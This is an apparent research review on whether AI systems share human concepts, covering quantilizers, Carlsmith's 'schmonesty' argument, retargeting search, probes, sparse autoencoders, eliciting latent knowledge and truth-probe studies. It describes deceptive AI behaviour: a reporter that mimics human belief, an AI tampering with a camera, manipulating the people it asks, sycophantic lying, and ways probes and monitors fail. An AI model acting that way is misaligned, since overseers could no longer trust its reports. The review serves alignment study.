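Agents with more accurate tables earned more reward, settled on the best actions sooner and took fewer immoral actions along the way. The correlation between accuracy and average reward was 0.48 for one kind of agent and 0.37 for the other. Even agents whose tables correlated with the true table at only about 0.35 did noticeably better than a standard method without a table.

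Wynn and colleagues propose that human-like representations are necessary for learning human values, but their experiment shows only that such representations make the learning faster and safer. The researchers also computed the similarities between actions from the moral scores the agent was trying to learn, which gave it much of the answer in advance. An agent that knows theft is morally close to fraud, for example, has already learned something about morality.

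In a follow-up position paper, *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems need shared concepts before anyone can try to align their values. They compare this to a young child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one with the same amount in it. The child and an adult will struggle to agree on a fair way to share the juice, even if both want to be fair. The comparison also suggests a reply, since an adult who understands the child's mistake can give her a share she is happy with without coming to believe that tall glasses hold more.

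### Concepts that any good predictor would have

If every capable predictor arrives at roughly the same concepts, designers may get human-like ones without trying. Jacob Cannell argued for such convergence in the comments on the first post in Sotala's series. He said that for a given task, set of data and limit on computation, there is one best way to organise the data, apart from equivalent encodings, so learners' solutions should become more alike as they approach it. He cited the early stages of vision, where brains and networks trained on natural images learn similar filters for edges and stripes. The theorem about natural latents makes this idea precise for some variables.

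In reply, Sotala (2015) pointed out two further assumptions, that the best organisation is the same for brain cells and digital computers, and that evolution has brought the brain close to it. He thought the second assumption held better in some subjects than others. People combine sight and touch in a nearly optimal way when they judge an object, but he expected the brain to be much worse at abstract mathematics, which humans took up only recently. By this reasoning, a capable AI might be more likely to share our concept of an edge than our mathematical concepts.

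Sotala also considered deliberately designing AI systems to form concepts as humans do. In a 2015 workshop paper, he reviewed evidence that the brain forms concepts using a fairly small set of rules. If AI systems used similar rules, they might learn concepts such as well-being and rights, which nobody can formally define.

Wentworth calls the idea that human concepts are natural for other capable minds the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he suggests that most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky come from this one difference. Wentworth expects that most human concepts have a faithful translation, of manageable length, into a strong AI's ontology. He then works out what would follow in an extreme case where they have none:

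- The AI could not pursue human values or reliably do what people mean, because nothing in its ontology would correspond to their words.
- If it cared about keeping humans around, it would care about its own version of "humans", and might replace us with something cheaper that fitted.
- Researchers who looked inside it would find only rough correlates of human concepts, which would fail in new situations.
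- It could be safely correctable only if correctability were such a natural concept that even this AI had it.

He gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point. If natural abstraction fails, he thinks 99% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of doom.

Yudkowsky replied with a less extreme view than the one Wentworth attributed to him. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects concepts about possible actions to differ more from human ones, and *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them, to differ most. For example, an AI might have no general notion of "easy to understand", because it doesn't experience effort, and might instead sort problems into seven categories by the kind of method that solves them. He counts human values and an AI's willingness to accept correction as heavily reflective.

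Lucius Bushnaq answered that anything that predicts people well has to model what goes on inside them. He expects an efficient model of people to include their values as fairly explicit variables, and perhaps even what they would value after more thought. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem, he said, helps to predict students' mistakes. Similarly, knowing the view someone is struggling to express helps to predict what she will say next.

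This is a good reply, because "easy for me to understand" is a reflective concept when a person uses it about herself, but for an AI, what people find easy is a fact about the outside world that it can learn from evidence. But the reply concerns only whether an AI would have the concept. Bushnaq saw little reason to expect an AI's own values to be related to its representation of ours in a way we would like.

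### Staying close to what people do

The second premise assumes that the system optimises strongly enough to reach strange cases. A designer could prevent that by limiting the optimisation. The best-known method is the *quantilizer*, proposed by Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher. It starts from a *base policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible action, such as the probability that a human worker would take it. It ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and picks one of those at random.

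Suppose the base policy chooses one of 10,000 recipes at random, as a cook might, and q = 0.01. The quantilizer then picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring recipes. If 10 of the 10,000 recipes are dangerous, and serving one does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm of the base policy is 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.001. In the worst case, all 10 are among the top 100, and the expected harm of the quantilizer is 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1.

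The same limit holds for any cost that is never negative. Write B(a) for the probability that the base policy takes action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer does. Discarding the lower-scoring actions and scaling up the rest multiplies each probability by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by the cost c(a) and adding over all actions gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base policy.

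With q = 0.01 and a base cost of 0.001, the limit is again 0.1.

The designer never has to specify the cost, and the system doesn't need a concept of it. The ranking could even use a concept of "good burrito" very different from ours. A human cook would almost never put a self-replicating robot in a burrito, so a quantilizer based on human cooks would almost never do so either. This is a strong objection to the claim that safety always requires human-like concepts.

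This protection limits how useful quantilizers are, since it works best on tasks people can already do reasonably well. Suppose a designer wants plans for a new kind of power plant, and only one in a million plans by human engineers would work. To get a working plan reliably, she needs q to be around one in a million. If the base policy again has an expected cost of 0.001, the limit becomes 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, which guarantees nothing if the worst possible cost is 1. The designer also needs a safe base policy, and a system trained to imitate people may do so badly in unfamiliar situations.

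### Asking people

A system that meets a doubtful case could instead ask someone, as people often do when they are unsure what an instruction covers. Carlsmith thinks that AI systems that aren't trying to seize power could often handle hard philosophical questions this way. A system doesn't need to know in advance how people will extend "death" or "diamond" to new cases if it can wait for their decision. Cappelen and Dever argue that we can find ways to communicate with AIs whose contents are alien to us, so even an AI with quite different concepts might be able to ask.

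Yudkowsky's objection, as Carlsmith reports it, begins with an AI trying to make as many paperclips as possible. Its search would lead it to borderline objects that it counts as paperclips and we don't. If its designers told it to ask us whether an object is a paperclip and see whether we say yes, it would find borderline cases of "ask", "us" and "say yes". For example, it might ask a misleading question, or ask someone it had trained to agree.

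Carlsmith answers that a concept has to withstand only the optimisation that a particular AI actually applies to it. If an assistant asks its user a question and gains nothing from getting one answer rather than another, it has no reason to look for strange ways of asking.

Asking has other limits that don't depend on bad motives. The system must notice that a case is doubtful, and the AI in the burrito story might not know that the robot is worth mentioning. It must also describe the case in terms that people understand. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) compares an AI that uses advanced concepts to a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with electronics and has to explain how they work. Even if an AI could explain itself, translating its concepts would add another point where it could mislead people.

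The AI also has to act when nobody is available to answer, and it might then rely on its own prediction of what people would say. Training can test these predictions only where somebody did respond, so they may be wrong in the cases that people never considered.

The hardest case for this approach is manipulation. If an AI asks whether a certain way of persuading people is manipulative, the way it asks may influence the answer. Carlsmith thinks even fairly basic safety requires an AI to extend the human concept of manipulation in ways we would endorse, including to situations we can't understand. He also thinks the problem is urgent, because most advanced AIs that people work with, including those that help with safety research, will probably be able to manipulate them.

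### Honesty and "schmonesty"

Carlsmith disagrees with the argument mainly about what sort of system people need. In the eighth essay of his series, he accepts that if an AI optimises the long-term future extremely hard for slightly wrong values, the result may be worthless to us. But he doesn't think anyone should build such an AI. He would rather have one that follows instructions and rejects "rogue" actions, such as resisting shutdown or taking over the world. He thinks this kind of AI can have somewhat alien concepts and still be safe.

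He imagines two AIs. One cares about honesty, and the other about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. If the first AI is safe partly because it refuses to lie for power, the second may be safe too, since schmonesty may rule out the same dangerous actions. People already rely on this kind of partial agreement. Bob and Sally may disagree about whether some far-fetched act would be honest, but this alone is no reason to expect Bob to lie in an unusual situation where Sally wouldn't.

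Whether an AI needs human-like concepts depends largely on how it uses them. Carlsmith contrasts recognising cats in new photographs with creating the most cat-like image possible. A network can recognise cats well even though carefully altered pictures fool it. Creating the most cat-like image requires a much more accurate concept of a cat, because the network searches for whatever scores highest. He thinks a commitment to honesty should work more like recognition. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds, without looking for the most honest act possible. Even if an AI did try to maximise "schmonesty", its own imperfect version of honesty, the result might be odd but wouldn't necessarily involve seizing power.

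The difficulty is that something else may still put pressure on the concept. If an AI is trying to make money and may not lie, every profitable plan that is dishonest but not "schmishonest" becomes attractive. Carlsmith discusses this as the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor". Suppose that the AI's filter wrongly lets through one dishonest plan in 1,000, and that its mistakes on different plans are independent. If the AI considers 100 dishonest plans, the chance that at least one gets through is

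1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10.

If it considers 10,000, the chance is over 99.99%. If those plans are also more profitable than honest ones, the AI will choose one of them, even though it never tried to maximise schmonesty.

This problem can arise with human concepts too. Carlsmith points out that even an AI with a perfectly human concept of honesty might find a way to take over without lying. Part of his remedy is to limit which dangerous options the AI has. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* he is criticising, expect a superintelligent AI to be constantly in situations radically unlike its training. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible but avoidable, at least for AIs of intermediate ability. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom.

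His argument refutes the claim that any difference in concepts leads to disaster. It doesn't show, and he doesn't claim, that the differences in real systems are small enough to avoid disaster. He thinks alien concepts make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, and he calls relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives "extremely dangerous".

### Does human writing shape what a system wants?

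Language models learn human concepts from an enormous amount of human writing. Carlsmith and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* agree on this but disagree about how much it affects what the models will pursue.

In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that training on human data makes AIs likelier to care about human concepts, but that this doesn't help much. They compare it to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting their typing errors, which makes the monkeys astronomically more likely to succeed, though they will still fail. An AI may have short internal codes for "love" and "kindness", and these may get mixed up with whatever drives its behaviour. But they expect a complicated tangle of drives, a few of them loosely related to human concepts. They cite chatbots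 that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic.

Carlsmith grants that an AI can know what honesty is without caring about it. But he argues that an AI has concepts of honesty and harmlessness before the later training that shapes its behaviour, so that training can make use of them. Natural selection, by contrast, could not have made early humans care about their genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. He also notes that researchers who look inside models often find features they recognise, though they may be more likely to notice these than unfamiliar ones. He adds that fairly simple training has produced good behaviour that carries over to many new situations. He argues that if a chatbot's strange behaviour is treated as evidence that alignment is hard, ordinary good behaviour should be treated as evidence that it is easier.

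He isn't confident that models have human-like motives. Some of their recorded reasoning strikes him as creepy and alien, and he thinks their motives would quite plausibly look strange to us if we understood them. But the misbehaviour he knew of when he wrote the essay mostly served goals people could recognise, such as finishing a task or being helpful. He adds that this could change quickly.

The monkey comparison shows that a huge improvement in the odds can still leave them hopeless, but not how bad the odds were to begin with. That depends on how closely an AI's values must match the right ones. If an AI must care about exactly the right things, Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that human text is not enough. Carlsmith's standard is easier to meet, because many slightly different concepts of honesty would lead an AI to reject the same dangerous actions.

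Experiments that trained models on insecure code provide some evidence for each side. The models began to act like a character who wishes people harm, which suggests, as Carlsmith would expect, that human concepts affect how training generalises. But the experiments also show that a system can organise its behaviour around a recognisably human concept that its designers didn't choose.

Yudkowsky replied to Wentworth that he doubts present training methods can robustly point an AI at what its designers want, even if there is a fairly short translation of it into the AI's ontology. He guessed that this was the larger part of their disagreement. Wentworth answered that they hardly disagreed about this, because he doesn't expect such training to point an AI robustly in any chosen direction either. His hopes depend mostly on finding some other way to aim a system at a concept it already has.

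## Finding the intended concept inside a trained model

Designers use examples, rewards and instructions to specify a concept from outside the network, but each of these can fit a rival concept just as well as the intended one. If the network already has the intended concept, designers could instead look for it among the network's internal states and connect it directly to the part of the system that selects actions.

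### Retargeting the search

Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* and called it "Just Retarget the Search". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained networks. With good enough tools for it, designers would:

1. find the AI's internal concept of what they want it to pursue,
2. find the internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal, and
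3. rewire that process so that its goal is the concept they found.

The delivery robot that recognised plastic strawberries but delivered them anyway shows why finding the intended concept inside a trained model could be useful. An engineer who found the robot's strawberry state and its planner could make the planner look for deliveries that would trigger that state. This would solve the control problem without further training, but only if the state she found was really about strawberries.

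The plan assumes that the AI has concepts close enough to ours and a general search process that can be given a new goal. Wentworth expects that designers would have to build their target from the AI's concepts, because they probably won't find it ready-made. He guesses that "what the user intends" will be easier to express this way than "human values". He wouldn't trust the plan with a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be fatal and the plan doesn't help anyone choose the right one.

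Several commenters doubted the assumption about search. A network might compare only ten plans, or a million, and pick the best. Most of its skill would then lie in the part that proposes the plans, and that part might suit only the old goal. One commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose shortcuts for judging a position all concern winning. Those shortcuts would be little use if the goal were to collect as many pawns as possible.

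Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to a point is a useful guide whichever point you want to reach. He also described someone whose job had included housing 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and moderating online debates. People can take on new goals like these. Still, a system with a general search process could pursue its new goal much less well than its old one, which would matter if it had to compete with systems that had not been retargeted.

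### Reading a concept with a probe

The usual way to look for a concept is a linear probe. At each layer, a network turns its input into a list of numbers, h. Let μ be the average of these lists over the training examples. In the form that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use, the probe estimates the probability that the input has some property as

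p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

The probe learns only the list of weights w. Training adjusts w until p fits the labels on the examples, while the network stays the same. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the probe measures how far the network's activity lies along it.

Suppose that a layer produces just two numbers, that μ = (1, 1), and that a probe for strawberries has learned w = (2, −1). If a picture gives h = (2, 0), then

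w · (h − μ) = 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3,

and the probe puts the probability of a strawberry at σ(3) ≈ 0.95.

An *intervention* tests whether the rest of the network relies on this direction. The engineer can remove the part of the activity that lies along w:

h′ = h − [w · (h − μ) ÷ (w · w)] w = (2, 0) − 0.6 × (2, −1) = (0.8, 0.6).

The probe now gives σ(0) = 0.5. If the network's identification of the strawberry also becomes uncertain, the network was probably using something along that direction. She can also add some of w to the activity for a plum and see whether the network then treats the plum as a strawberry.

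A probe needs labels, so the engineer must already know which concept she wants. A *sparse autoencoder* proposes concepts without them. It is a small extra network that rewrites h as a long list of features, f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from the list:

f = max(0, Eh + b) and ĥ = Df + c.

Training chooses the matrices E and D and the constants b and c to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ × (sum of the features).

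The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance. Each column of D has length 1 so that the autoencoder can't lower the penalty just by shrinking f and enlarging D. A researcher then looks at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and names the feature.

An autoencoder's penalty on total feature activation can favour the wrong concept. Suppose a network represents "red" as (1, 0) and "strawberry" as (0, 1), so that a red strawberry gives (1, 1). An autoencoder with a separate feature for each concept has a total activation of 2 for a red strawberry, while one with a single feature for the combination has a total of only √2 ≈ 1.41. If the autoencoder has room for the extra feature, the penalty favours a "red strawberry" feature, even though the network represents colour and kind separately. An engineer who labelled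 that feature "strawberry" and used it to detect strawberries would miss green ones.

This formula also doesn't guarantee that two training runs will find the same features. An engineer could train several autoencoders and distrust any feature that appears in only one. But a bias built into the penalty affects every run, so even a feature that appears in all of them may not be the intended concept.

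### When a state counts as a representation

A successful probe shows that someone can read a property off the network's activity, but not that the network represents the property. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) takes three criteria for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science. The first two, information and use, resemble the principles that Chalmers described. The third is that the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. She argues that these criteria can be combined into different theories of representation, including those based on function, and describes an experiment for each criterion.

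Suppose a language model has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", and a researcher has a probe for whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

*Information.* The probe must succeed on sentences it didn't see in training. This shows that the activity reduces uncertainty about the subject's number.

To test whether the model uses information about grammatical number, the researcher edits its internal activity to remove that information. If the model was using it, probabilities of 99% for "is" and 1% for "are" should move towards 50% each. If the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its output may be worse, but it still treats the subject as singular, so the change isn't evidence that it was using the information the researcher meant to remove.

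The edit must also leave other properties alone. If it scrambled the model's record of which noun goes with which verb, a change in the output would not be evidence about number. Harding suggests training probes for other properties too, and checking that their outputs stay roughly the same after the edit. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the activity, so she also recommends checking the edit against several different probes for number.

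If the model wrongly prefers "wave" to "waves" after a singular subject, it may have treated the subject as plural, or it may have failed for some unrelated reason. To test this, the researcher shifts the activity that represents number towards "singular" and leaves everything else alone. If the model then prefers "waves", the original activity probably misrepresented the subject's number.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, on Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so, which means a state can't carry false information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation off its list of criteria because it holds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. A designer still has reason to test whether a state can misrepresent, because a state that can't be wrong raises Fodor's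 disjunction problem again.

Harding allows that if two properties are correlated and no edit can change one without changing the other, there may be no fact about which of them the model's internal state represents.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what would make a state work like a belief that a statement is true. They propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to some degree:

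- *Accuracy:* it is mostly right where the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence:* it gives consistent answers to rephrased, negated and combined statements.
- *Uniformity:* the same way of reading it works across subjects, such as cities and plants.
- *Use:* the model relies on it, in the way that people rely on beliefs, to decide what to write.

They don't list misrepresentation, since anything that represents truth can give a statement the wrong truth value. In earlier work, they tested a probe that did well on accuracy but failed on coherence. It got over 80% of common facts right, but only 40–60% once they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

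Accuracy is a weak test of whether researchers have found a model's concept of truth. They can test only on statements whose truth they know, and for those statements truth coincides with properties like "true and easy to check online" and "true and believed by most Westerners". How the model uses the concept is a better test but harder to apply. If an edit marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, a model advising someone in the rain might recommend a newspaper instead. But a model deceiving its user would also rely on true beliefs, so researchers can't predict the edit's effect without knowing the model's goal.

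### The direct translator and the human simulator

The most troublesome of these alternatives to truth is "what a person would believe". *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for ARC, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. The AI then chooses a sequence whose forecast looks good to people, but that sequence might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

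If someone has tampered with a camera, the predictor has to account for the tampering to forecast the camera's picture. Designers could therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about it. They would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope it stays honest in harder ones.

A reporter could learn to be a *direct translator*. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and turns the result into an answer like "in a robber's pack". The reporter could instead learn to be a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

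| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no |
| A thief leaves a fake that nobody can detect | no | yes |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows an old recording | no | yes |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data with reliable labels, so both reporters get the same score. If the labellers make mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it models the labelling process itself.

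Designers could try to favour the translator by giving the reporter an extra reward when its answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how the simulator could earn this reward too. It can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the video, so its answers depend on the state but don't report what the state contains. If the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator, this randomised version is too.

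### Why the translator only seems simple

*Some thoughts on human abstractions* argues that "what is really there" is not necessarily easier to specify than a whole model of human error. In its example, a person looks at things and decides whether they are trees. A convincing fake can fool her procedure, but a network that predicts people will learn that procedure because it explains what she does.

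Her idea of an actual tree might be whatever she would conclude after studying as much biology as she wanted. But her studies might never reach a conclusion, or might reach a wrong one. Even if they succeeded, the result would be less useful for predicting what she does now. Telling the network "I mean the *actual* tree" doesn't help, because it then has to interpret "actual".

The post also gives an opposing argument, which it credits to the researcher Collin Burns and calls excellent. Suppose we had a list of correct answers to questions that people can't yet answer, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, is true. If the model contained those answers, a direct translator would match the list, but a human simulator wouldn't. Twenty yes-or-no answers take only 20 bits, and someone guessing at random would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting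 them all right. A short list could therefore pick out the translator, although nobody has such a list today.

The post accepts that the translator may have a short description in this sense. But a short description can require an enormous amount of computation, because you can describe the solution to a very hard problem just by stating the problem. A trained network must contain the steps of the translation. The post compares this to a person in a room with a computer that simulates every molecule in a scene. She understands that you want to know if there is a tree, but she still has to work that out from the molecules.

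This is a good reply to the claim that a short description makes the translator easy to learn. The difficulty of translation depends on the network's ontology. If "tree" is a natural latent there, the gap between the network's ontology and the human concept could be small. Much of the post's remaining optimism depends on that possibility, though it predicts that the gap will grow as models become more capable.

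### The search for a truth direction

One way to avoid rewarding a human simulator is to use no human answers at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried this with a method called contrast-consistent search. They took questions like "Are cats mammals?" and gave a model each one twice, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". A probe assigned probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the two versions being true. The researchers trained the probe to minimise

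[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes the probe for giving both versions 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01, while two probabilities of 0.5 score 0.25. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ everywhere leaves the score unchanged, so the method doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true". The researchers reported the accuracy of whichever reading did better.

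Across ten data sets and five models, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. For one model, this cut the accuracy of its answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed high, at 83.8%. The model's activity apparently still carried the right answers when its output was wrong.

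Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the method's two terms don't single out truth. A probe can also get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. It outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that have the property, and the reverse for the others, so both terms are zero for every question. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so they ran experiments to see what training does find.

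Researchers gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of chance. In many runs, the probe instead identified the added word 100% of the time.

In another experiment, the prompt included a random opinion from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. This is less surprising given that the prompt also said everyone copied her answers, which made her opinion a good predictor of the text that came next. But it is still the failure ARC feared, in which a method meant to find truth finds what somebody believes. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains part of the problem. The method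 first removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the "Yes" or "No" at the end, but the next most prominent difference may not be truth.

### Do truth probes work on new data?

Later studies mostly trained probes on labelled statements and tested them on other kinds of statements. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally failed on new tasks, while *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reported that they generalised well.

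Poulis and colleagues found that the result depends on which layer researchers probe. They trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on such statements. But in layers 4–10 they rated true negated statements, like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", as false and false ones as true. A direction that tracked whether the city and country belong together would produce this pattern. Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds of statement well.

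The results also depended on the type of task. For arithmetic, and for statements that required counting several cities, a truth direction appeared only in later layers, and probes became less reliable as the number of steps increased. A researcher who tested only one layer on simple facts could easily mistake what she found for a general truth direction.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of statements on Llama 3.3 70B. They measured the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen honest example above a randomly chosen dishonest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others. They scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying:

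- *Sycophantic lying.* The model answered a science question, then changed its answer after a user who claimed to be an expert preferred a different one.
- *Expectation-inverted lying.* The prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as a lie because it broke the user's expectation.

A model that changes its answer for a supposed expert may have been persuaded, in which case the probe had no lie to detect. In the second data set, a probe that tracked only factual truth would score near 0, because the labels treat true statements as lies. A score near 0.5 suggests that the probes reliably tracked neither truth nor the user's expectations.

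A single probe trained on all the data sets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions ranging from ones that work everywhere to ones that work for a single kind of statement. However, a direction that works everywhere need not correspond to a single concept. Suppose a model stores factual truth in one number and honesty towards a user in another, and each number stays at 0 when it isn't relevant. The direction (1, 1) perfectly separates true from false and honest from dishonest, even though the model stores the two separately.

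Interventions give a further reason for doubt. Pushing the model's activity along a direction specific to one kind of statement made it more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general direction made performance slightly worse. By Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, the general direction does well on uniformity, but there is little evidence that the model uses it. A narrower direction might therefore be better for editing, though it would be less useful for monitoring.

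### Concepts that move during training

Further training can also change where a model represents a concept. Ying and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat models made from them. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the largest base model, while similar probes scored 0.62 in its chat version. Chat training had apparently moved the model's representation of sycophancy further from its representation of other kinds of truth. Wentworth anticipated this sort of difficulty when he said that designers would probably have to retarget the search repeatedly during training.

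Designers might also edit a concept to influence what a model learns from further training. For example, GPT-4o learned a broad ill will from insecure code. An engineer who had found a direction for that ill will could subtract it from the network's activity throughout fine-tuning. Strengthening the direction would then not improve the training score, so the model would have to learn to fit the examples in another way. After fine-tuning, the engineer would stop subtracting the direction and test the model on questions unrelated to code.

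Whether this changed how the model generalised would depend on whether the direction carried all of the ill will. Ying and colleagues found five directions at right angles to one another, each of which distinguished true from false across all the kinds of truth they studied. If ill will has several directions too, training could still use the ones the engineer had missed.
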